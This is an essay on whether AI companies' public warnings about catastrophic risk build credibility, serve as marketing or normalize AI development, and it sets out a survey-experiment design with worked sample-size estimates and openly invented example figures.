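On 12 February 2026, seventeen days after *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay both a warning and a pitch deck, and says the timing was no coincidence. It argues that when investors are told AI is the most consequential technology in history, they hear a promise of profit. They may also see Anthropic's claim to be responsible as an advantage over its competitors.

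One passage in Amodei's essay is meant as a warning about concentrated wealth and inequality, but it might appeal to investors because it also forecasts enormous returns. Amodei imagined AI companies and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion.

The timing is still weak evidence. Investors usually negotiate a financing of that size for weeks or months, so many of them had probably decided before they could read the essay. The New Republic quotes no investor who was influenced by it. Anthropic's growth also gave investors an ordinary reason to buy shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes the company as one of the fastest-growing start-ups ever. OpenAI, which wrote about risk far less often that year, had a valuation of $852 billion that spring. Warnings may still help a company raise money,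 since OpenAI was older and better known, but a company could clearly attract very large investments without warning as much as Anthropic did.

In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The company was worth $965 billion by then. Bloomberg noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". An investor might take the June post as a boast about how capable the company's models were becoming, but might also worry that a company that wanted a slowdown would earn less.

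In the January essay, Amodei wrote that many people had advised Anthropic to stop contradicting the government on regulation and chip exports, but that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. He wanted to show that companies could be frank without hurting their business. The increase also weakens the argument that his warnings are credible because they go against his own interest, although the valuation might have risen faster if he had kept quiet.

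Investors' documents would be much better evidence than dates. Firms that put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company normally write down why. If memos by Anthropic's investors from January and February 2026 cited the company's candour about danger as a reason to invest, or described the dangers as a sign of how valuable the technology would be, The New Republic's argument would be much stronger.

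There is more testimony about employees, mostly from Jacob Coxon. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, quotes him as writing that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". By his account, the belief that a careful company should build AI first keeps people working on systems that frighten them. He also said that excessive fear of OpenAI and China was being used to justify going faster.

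Coxon is credible in some respects. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone who only wanted to damage the company would have left out. But he had worked there for just four months and was generalizing about hundreds of colleagues.

Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon, fits this description. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence but was "trying its best", and he kept his job. Neither man said that Anthropic's public warnings had attracted him. People who already feared AI may have chosen the company where others shared that fear, which would also explain the warnings. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and his fear led him to leave both.

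Some critics who share Anthropic's fears say that early investors and recruits supported the company because they understood that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models that it described as pushing the frontier. Some employees have replied that holding back was a general strategy at the time and never a promise. The critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken safety laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation, and they want its staff to treat it as an ordinary AI company.

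If the critics are right about those early supporters, a reputation for caution brought Anthropic money and talent. But the supporters seem to have relied largely on what Amodei told them in private, so this is poor evidence about the effect of his public warnings. Researchers could ask recent recruits and people who turned down offers what they had read before deciding. They should also ask about pay, since Anthropic's shares were a strong reason to join regardless of a person's views on extinction risk.

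### Sober concern and "quasi-religious" doom

Near the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism". He used the word for both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this caused a backlash and made AI risk a partisan issue.

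He also called it absurd to shrug off the danger, and he wrote that some policymakers denied that AI carried any risks. His own position, which was to start with limited rules, fell between the two he rejected. Later in the essay he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

Critics can read this as dismissing people who deny the danger as foolish and people who want to stop building AI as zealots. On this reading, the only reasonable view left is that companies like Anthropic should keep building carefully, which suits those companies. Amodei also argued that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of its behaviour turn out to be wrong. That may be true, but it gives AI developers more authority to judge whether building AI is safe.

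His distinction between sober and religious language is also not very clear. The essay opens with a scene from *Contact*, a science fiction film, and takes a section title from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also contains plenty of apocalyptic language, such as its description of AI as a test that a species may fail, leading to its destruction.

Amodei's defenders can answer that the distinction he draws between himself and doomers is more about evidence than style. He left room for "much more significant action" if the danger became clearer, and he conceded that people who doubted the risks might be right. Anyone who wants officials to take catastrophe seriously has to overcome the suspicion that he belongs to a cult. By criticizing doomers, Amodei may have persuaded politicians to listen to concerns they would have ignored from an activist.

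Coxon's testimony supports part of each reading. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. They might need to do this to get a hearing. But if he is right, the public is also judging whether to accept these companies based on a milder account of the risk than many of their leaders believe.

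The sober tone of Amodei's essay did not prevent AI risk from becoming partisan. Trump called the warnings a hoax eight months after the essay came out. Dima reports that Trump's voters were more likely than Harris's to think AI employees' warnings were a marketing strategy, although respondents in all six countries were more inclined to think the warnings were sincere than insincere. The essay also did not drive more radical proposals out of politics. Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a Washington forum on AI. Amodei's criticism of doomers might still have kept others from joining Sanders and Bannon.

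### Calls for a slowdown

Anthropic's endorsements of a slowdown are the most obvious evidence against the normalization account. A company that wanted people to accept its work would be unlikely to tell them that the work was moving too fast. But in its June post, Anthropic made its support conditional, warning that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

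Karl Bode, a critic of the technology industry, thought the condition made the statement worthless. He argued in *Selling You The End Of The World* that the post asked for no meaningful pause, and that headlines claiming otherwise gave Anthropic free marketing as a powerful and ethical company. He predicted that the AI companies would never take such a pause. Anthropic's later behaviour counts partly against him, because Amodei dropped the condition in September and announced a six-week training delay in November. But Bode could reasonably say that six weeks is not what most people mean by a pause.

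A conditional promise could make building more acceptable. When Anthropic says it would stop if everyone else did, a listener may conclude that it has no choice but to continue until then, and she might criticize it less than she would a company that had never mentioned stopping. But Anthropic's statements also gave people who wanted a slowdown a powerful ally. In January, Amodei dismissed substantial slowing as untenable, and by September he was calling for companies to do it. Anyone who had taken his January essay as the limit of respectable opinion would then have had to accept calls for a slowdown as respectable.

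Employees' public criticism raises the same difficulty. Readers of Hubinger's post may admire a company that lets its staff criticize it in public, or they may be appalled that it is building superintelligence without a plan. They may take the employees' signatures on the July letter as proof that even insiders want outside control, or that conscientious people are in charge. If critics hold that a company's silence, its warnings and its employees' dissent all make building the systems seem acceptable, no statement could count against their theory.

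Those who argue that the warnings make building the systems seem acceptable would have to say in advance what would prove them wrong. If people who read a call for a slowdown became more willing to prohibit superhuman AI and no more willing to trust Anthropic with it, the call would have made building it seem less acceptable, whatever the company intended. If they became more afraid but also more comfortable with Anthropic going first, the call would have helped make building it seem acceptable. The Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times can't distinguish these outcomes, because Ipsos did not ask whom people would trust to build AI at the slower pace.

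In her annual speech that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing AI were clear about the danger, Europe should be clear too. Dima reports that she then invited the leading companies to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace. She accepted their account of the risk and treated them as partners in managing it, as one would expect if the warnings had both credibility and normalization effects. However, she may have been ready to work with the companies before they warned her, since the Commission had spent much of the past year trying to expand Europe's computing capacity.

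At the forum with Bannon, Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI to gain more wealth and power, Common Dreams reported. He took the danger at least as seriously as von der Leyen did, and he wanted to take those decisions away from the companies.

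## How a study could separate the effects

Researchers could separate the effects of lab warnings by showing different people the same warning and changing only its apparent source. Hoes and Gilardi have tested AI headlines on more than 10,000 people, so an experiment of roughly the necessary size is feasible.

### One warning from several speakers

The experiment would randomly assign participants to four groups. Three would read the same short text saying that advanced AI could escape human control and kill a very large number of people. Each of these groups would be told the text came from a different source: the chief executive of a company that builds frontier AI, a former employee of that company, or an academic with no connection to it. The fourth group would read an unrelated text of the same length.

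Half the people in each group would read one more sentence, saying that the company is now training a more capable model. In this factorial design, each speaker appears both with and without this reminder, which produces eight groups, or cells.

The percentages below are invented. They represent the share of each cell that thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

| Speaker | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
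|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 56% | 51% |
| Former employee | 58% | 58% |
| Academic | 57% | 57% |
| No warning | 50% | 50% |

With these results, the chief executive's warning would have a credibility effect of 6 points without the reminder and 1 point with it, while the academic's would have an effect of 7 points either way. People would therefore be discounting the executive's warning mainly because of the company's conduct. An experiment would find a discount of 1 point if it never mentioned the new model and 6 points if it always did.

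The former employee has seen the company's systems from the inside but no longer works on them. If she persuades more people than the executive does, his interests are a likely reason. If she persuades more people than the academic does, her inside knowledge probably helps. The study also needs the group that reads only the reminder, because news of a more capable model could alarm people by itself.

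Researchers should not invent a quotation for a real person. They could use the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, which both executives and academics signed, if they found a former employee who also endorses it. Describing the speakers only by their jobs would test the effect of the role. Naming Amodei would also test the effect of participants' existing opinions of him, so a study of Anthropic in particular should include his name.

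If no speaker changes anyone's mind, the text may have been too weak. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on the wording of AI articles that checks for this problem with a "Doomsday" group, whose members read articles about severe risks to society. If even they don't change their views, the experiment probably can't detect smaller effects.

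### Separate questions about fear, building, trust and policy

After the reading, everyone would answer questions on four subjects:

- **Belief in the risk:** how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity within thirty years.
- **Acceptance of building:** whether companies should build superhuman AI now, only after showing that they can control it, or never.
- **Trust:** whether this company should be one of those that build it.
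- **Policy:** whether the government should require testing, enforce a slowdown or ban such systems.

A single "concern" score would not show opposite changes in belief that AI is dangerous and opposition to building it. If a warning raised the share of people who hold that belief by 5 percentage points and lowered the share who object to building AI by 5 points, the average of the two would not change. The CBS News poll and the Engagious focus groups have already shown that answers to the two questions can diverge.

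Normalization is the hardest effect to measure because it means people accept building AI more without fearing it less. A study could reach the wrong conclusion by comparing warned and unwarned people who gave the same estimate of the risk after reading. Suppose the warning frightens some people who have always been relaxed about new technology. Because they now count among the frightened, frightened people in the warned group look more accepting of AI than those in the unwarned group, even though nobody has become more accepting.

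A better method is to ask everyone the same hypothetical question, such as whether companies should build superhuman AI if experts agreed it had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Since the stated risk is the same for everyone, a higher share saying yes after a warning would be good evidence of normalization.

Researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. With four outcomes and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent if the tests are independent, so they should name the outcome that matters for each claim. Someone who expects discounting might predict that the executive will raise belief by at least 3 points less than the academic. Critics who expect normalization could make a similarly specific prediction for each of its four signs, from a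 sense of inevitability to a willingness to invest.

### How many people the experiment needs

The necessary sample depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance, called power, of detecting a real effect. These choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the formula. When about half of people give a particular answer, detecting a 5-point difference between two cells requires

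2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people in each.

Testing whether the reminder changes the speaker's effect means estimating a difference between two differences. This estimate uses four cells, each with its own random error, so the first 2 in the formula becomes a 4 and the required sample size doubles to about 3,140 people per cell.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per cell | People in all eight cells |
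|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference between two cells | 1,570 | 12,560 |
| A 5-point change in the speaker's effect due to the reminder | 3,140 | 25,120 |
| A 2.5-point change in the speaker's effect due to the reminder | 12,560 | 100,480 |

A sample of 25,000 is large but possible, since YouGov questioned nearly 21,000 Americans on one day in April 2023. With a smaller budget, researchers could drop the former-employee cells and keep the other six, which would take about 18,800 people.

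Asking the main questions both before and after the reading would make the experiment more precise. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* warns that the common design, which measures opinions only afterwards, can miss small effects. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 over four months. That correlation would reduce the required sample from 3,140 people per cell to about 1,850.

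Weighting the sample to match the population can cancel this gain. Annenberg's weights inflated the variance by a factor of 1.67, which would bring the required sample size back to about 3,100. Researchers who mainly want to compare speakers could analyse the unweighted answers, but the result would describe the participants better than the country.

### How fast persuasion fades

The best-known evidence that persuasive effects fade quickly comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as Texas governor. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned when television advertising began in each media market and how much ran there, and polled voters throughout. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads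 ran. The ads' effect the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

Perry's main ad showed sweeping landscapes and praised Texan values, so it gave viewers little to remember. Newspaper opinion pieces contain more argument, and their effects last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five published articles or none, then questioned them again. About half the effect remained after ten days, and little more had faded by day thirty.

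Studies of conversations have followed participants for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on British adults who discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and contacted the participants again months later.

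| What people saw or did | Time until the later measurement | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Television campaign ads | One week | About none |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | About 50% |
| Conversation with a chatbot | One month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with a chatbot | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 5% |

The effect of who gives a warning may fade faster than the effect of the argument itself. Coppock (2017) analysed 18 experiments in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* and found that 44 percent of the average effect remained after ten days. Treatments that gave people new information kept 58 percent of their effect, but telling people what most economists thought kept 15 percent. If the effect of naming a chief executive as the source fades as quickly as the effect of citing economists, the difference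 between an executive's warning and an academic's could disappear within weeks.

An endorsement by a politician would be a closer comparison, but Coppock's estimate for that kind of endorsement was too imprecise to use. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that researchers almost always measure the effect of such endorsements in the same survey that delivers them.

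Coppock also doubted the sleeper effect, the idea that people forget their distrust of a source before they forget its message. Attempts to demonstrate it have usually failed, and none of his experiments produced a delayed effect, though he conceded that they probably did not create the right conditions. A follow-up to the warning experiment could test this by checking whether the executive's warning becomes more persuasive over time relative to the academic's.

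Researchers should repeat the questions after ten days, thirty days and six months, without showing the warning again. They would need a larger sample to detect an effect that has shrunk. If a difference of 5 percentage points between two cells fell to 2.5, they would need 6,280 people in each cell to detect it. In the opinion-piece experiment, 69 percent of the online participants answered after thirty days. At that rate, each cell would have to start with about 9,100 people.

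Combining the cells with and without the reminder doubles the number of people per speaker, so the 25,000-person experiment could detect smaller differences between speakers than this suggests. If it also adjusted for earlier answers, it could probably detect a lasting difference of about 2.5 points between speakers, but it could not detect whether the reminder still had an effect.

Repeated warnings are harder to study. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or clip could last up to a week. They concluded that measuring the cumulative effect of several exposures to partisan media would take an unrealistic number of participants. A Texas-style trial that ran extracts from a warning as advertisements for several weeks in randomly chosen media markets might be better suited to slow effects such as normalization.

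### Measuring opinion around a real statement

An experiment can show how a warning affects people who read it, but measuring the effect of a warning issued in the real world requires a panel that answered the same questions shortly before it came out. This is practical because the dates of congressional hearings are public and companies sometimes give reporters advance copies of essays. Researchers could interview the panel the week before the warning, then interview a randomly chosen half again within three days and the other half a month later.

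To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point change in views of AI's impact, the Annenberg panel would need about 3,900 returning participants instead of the 1,241 it had. A study that surveyed people only days apart might need somewhat fewer, because their answers would have less time to drift.

Other news could still interfere, as it did in September 2026. Repeating the exercise around six or more statements would help, because unrelated events should push opinion in different directions. But this fails if companies make these statements in response to alarming news, as Amodei did after the Hugging Face attack.

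The panel would also need a better measure of exposure. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby note that people remember poorly what they have read, and that their errors can be related to their politics. Researchers could list several statements, one of them invented, and ask which ones people had heard about. The share who say they had heard about the invented one would give a rough estimate of how much people overstate their exposure.

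People who follow AI news differ from those who don't, so comparing their beliefs could be misleading even if their answers were accurate. Researchers could offer to pay a random half of the panel to watch ten minutes of a hearing. Suppose 60 percent of that half watch, compared with 10 percent of the other half, and belief in the risk ends up 2 points higher in the half offered money. Dividing 2 points by 0.5, the difference in viewing rates, gives an effect of 4 points among people who watched because of the payment. This assumes that the offer itself did not change anyone's opinion.

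### Lawmakers, staff and other elites

Elites are harder to recruit, but Coppock and his co-authors got about 2,200 to take part in their experiment by emailing 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals. They offered no payment because many officials are not allowed to accept gifts. Some journalists replied that their employers did not let them answer surveys.

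The opinion pieces changed elite views less than public ones, and the gap varied widely by subject. On the study's combined scales, the effect on elites was about four-fifths of the effect on the public for an article defending Wall Street, but about one-fifth for one proposing a flat tax. All the articles took libertarian positions. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote most of them, and two of the study's three authors worked there. The articles' politics may have affected who was open to persuasion, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the effects of AI warnings.

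With 2,200 people spread over eight cells, researchers could detect only differences of about 12 points or more, but with just two cells, the executive and the academic, they could detect differences of about 6. Researchers studying elites should therefore focus on one narrow question. They could recruit through repeated surveys of officials, like those run by Hatz and colleagues, or randomize what experts read, as Field did.

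Congressional staff read briefings more often than they answer surveys, so researchers could also test briefings. An organization that already briefs staff could write one page on loss of control of AI and randomly attribute its main claim to either a company or an academic, both of whom had endorsed it. Staff would rate the evidence and recommend whether their office should act. In a blinded version, they would rate the page before and after learning who made the claim, so any change would come from the name.

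A study would have to randomize by office, because colleagues talk to each other. Congress has 535 voting members, so even with one reply from every office, the study could again detect only differences of about 12 points or more. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members, so a larger study would be possible there.

Hearing transcripts would cover lawmakers who never answer surveys. Researchers could remove names, parties and dates from each remark about AI, then have two people independently record whether the speaker treats catastrophe as possible, cites a company's warning, questions the company's motives or proposes a rule. Comparing each member's remarks before and after an executive's testimony would show whether the member's language changed. Researchers would also need anonymous staff surveys, because members may not believe what they say in hearings.

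### A rough estimate for one company

Experiments and polls measure different parts of a company's influence, and multiplying the parts gives a rough total. Suppose one of Anthropic's warnings raises belief in catastrophic risk by 4 points among people who hear it. Take exposure as 69 percent, the share in the poll reported by The Straits Times who said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Suppose that half the effect survives for a month and that 30 percent of it would not have happened without Anthropic. The lasting rise in belief due to the company is then

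4 × 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.4 points.

A change of 0.4 percentage points represents about a million American adults, but it is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Detecting it 80% of the time would require two independent samples of about 245,000 people each.

Doubling any term doubles the result, so the most uncertain terms matter most. The table changes one term at a time. Its ranges are guesses, except for survival, where 5 percent comes from the human conversations and 58 percent from Coppock's information treatments.

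| Term | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who hear the warning | 1 point | 0.10 | 8 points | 0.83 |
| Exposure | 5% | 0.03 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Share of the effect that survives | 5% | 0.04 | 58% | 0.48 |
| Share that would not have happened without the company | 5% | 0.07 | 90% | 1.24 |

The estimate ranges from effectively zero, with every term at its low value, to 3.3 points, with every term at its high value. The range for exposure is wide because the 69 percent refers to news about several companies, and far fewer people may have seen a particular Anthropic essay. A few good survey questions could narrow that range cheaply.

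The share that would not have happened without the company has the widest range, and no poll can measure it directly. It would help if the experiment also compared people who read only the academic's warning with people who read the academic's and then the executive's. If the academic's warning alone raised belief by 4 points and the two together raised it by 5.2, the executive's would have added 1.2 points, or 30 percent of the effect of a single warning. This comparison would still leave out the possibility that journalists would have given other people's warnings more space if Anthropic had kept quiet.

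Repeated warnings could have a larger total effect. If Anthropic issued a similar warning every month, each would add about 0.8 points at first, and half of that would remain when the next one came. The total effect, measured just after each warning, would level off at about 1.7 points. It would be lower if people learned to ignore the warnings, which seems likely, and higher if the part that remains after the first month lasts for years.

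### From belief to catastrophic risk

A rise in belief can make a catastrophe less likely only if it leads somebody to act differently. Researchers would have to estimate several further links between belief and the likelihood of catastrophe, and each could help or do harm.

| Link | How it could lower the risk | How it could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, or how much people prioritize the issue | Voters press politicians to act | People feel helpless and stop paying attention |
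| Policy | Governments require tests or slow development | Governments race to build AI before their rivals |
| Compliance | Companies follow the rules, and the rules address real dangers | Companies evade them, or work moves to less careful developers |
| Acceptance of building | Money and staff move from careless companies to careful ones | More money and staff speed up the whole industry |

Salience is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people in the follow-up surveys to name their most important issues. They should also give respondents a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. In their own study, a conversation with a chatbot made people donate more to charity immediately, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about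 four and a half months later.

To study the policy link, researchers would need the case histories and elite studies, since public opinion is only one influence on a law. To measure compliance, they would need access to companies' safety tests and incident reports after a law took effect. They would also have to judge whether the required precautions worked, which opinion surveys can't show.

Some invented numbers show why the signs matter. Suppose each extra point of public belief raises the chance of a strong safety law by 0.2 percentage points, companies have a 60 percent chance of obeying it, and obedience lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A 0.4-point rise in belief would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by

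0.4 × 0.002 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0000048,

or about 5 in a million. Now suppose the same warnings also raise the chance of a race between governments by 0.1 percentage points, and that a race would add half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. That increases it by 0.001 × 0.005, which is also 5 in a million. The warnings would have made people more worried and left the danger almost exactly where it was.
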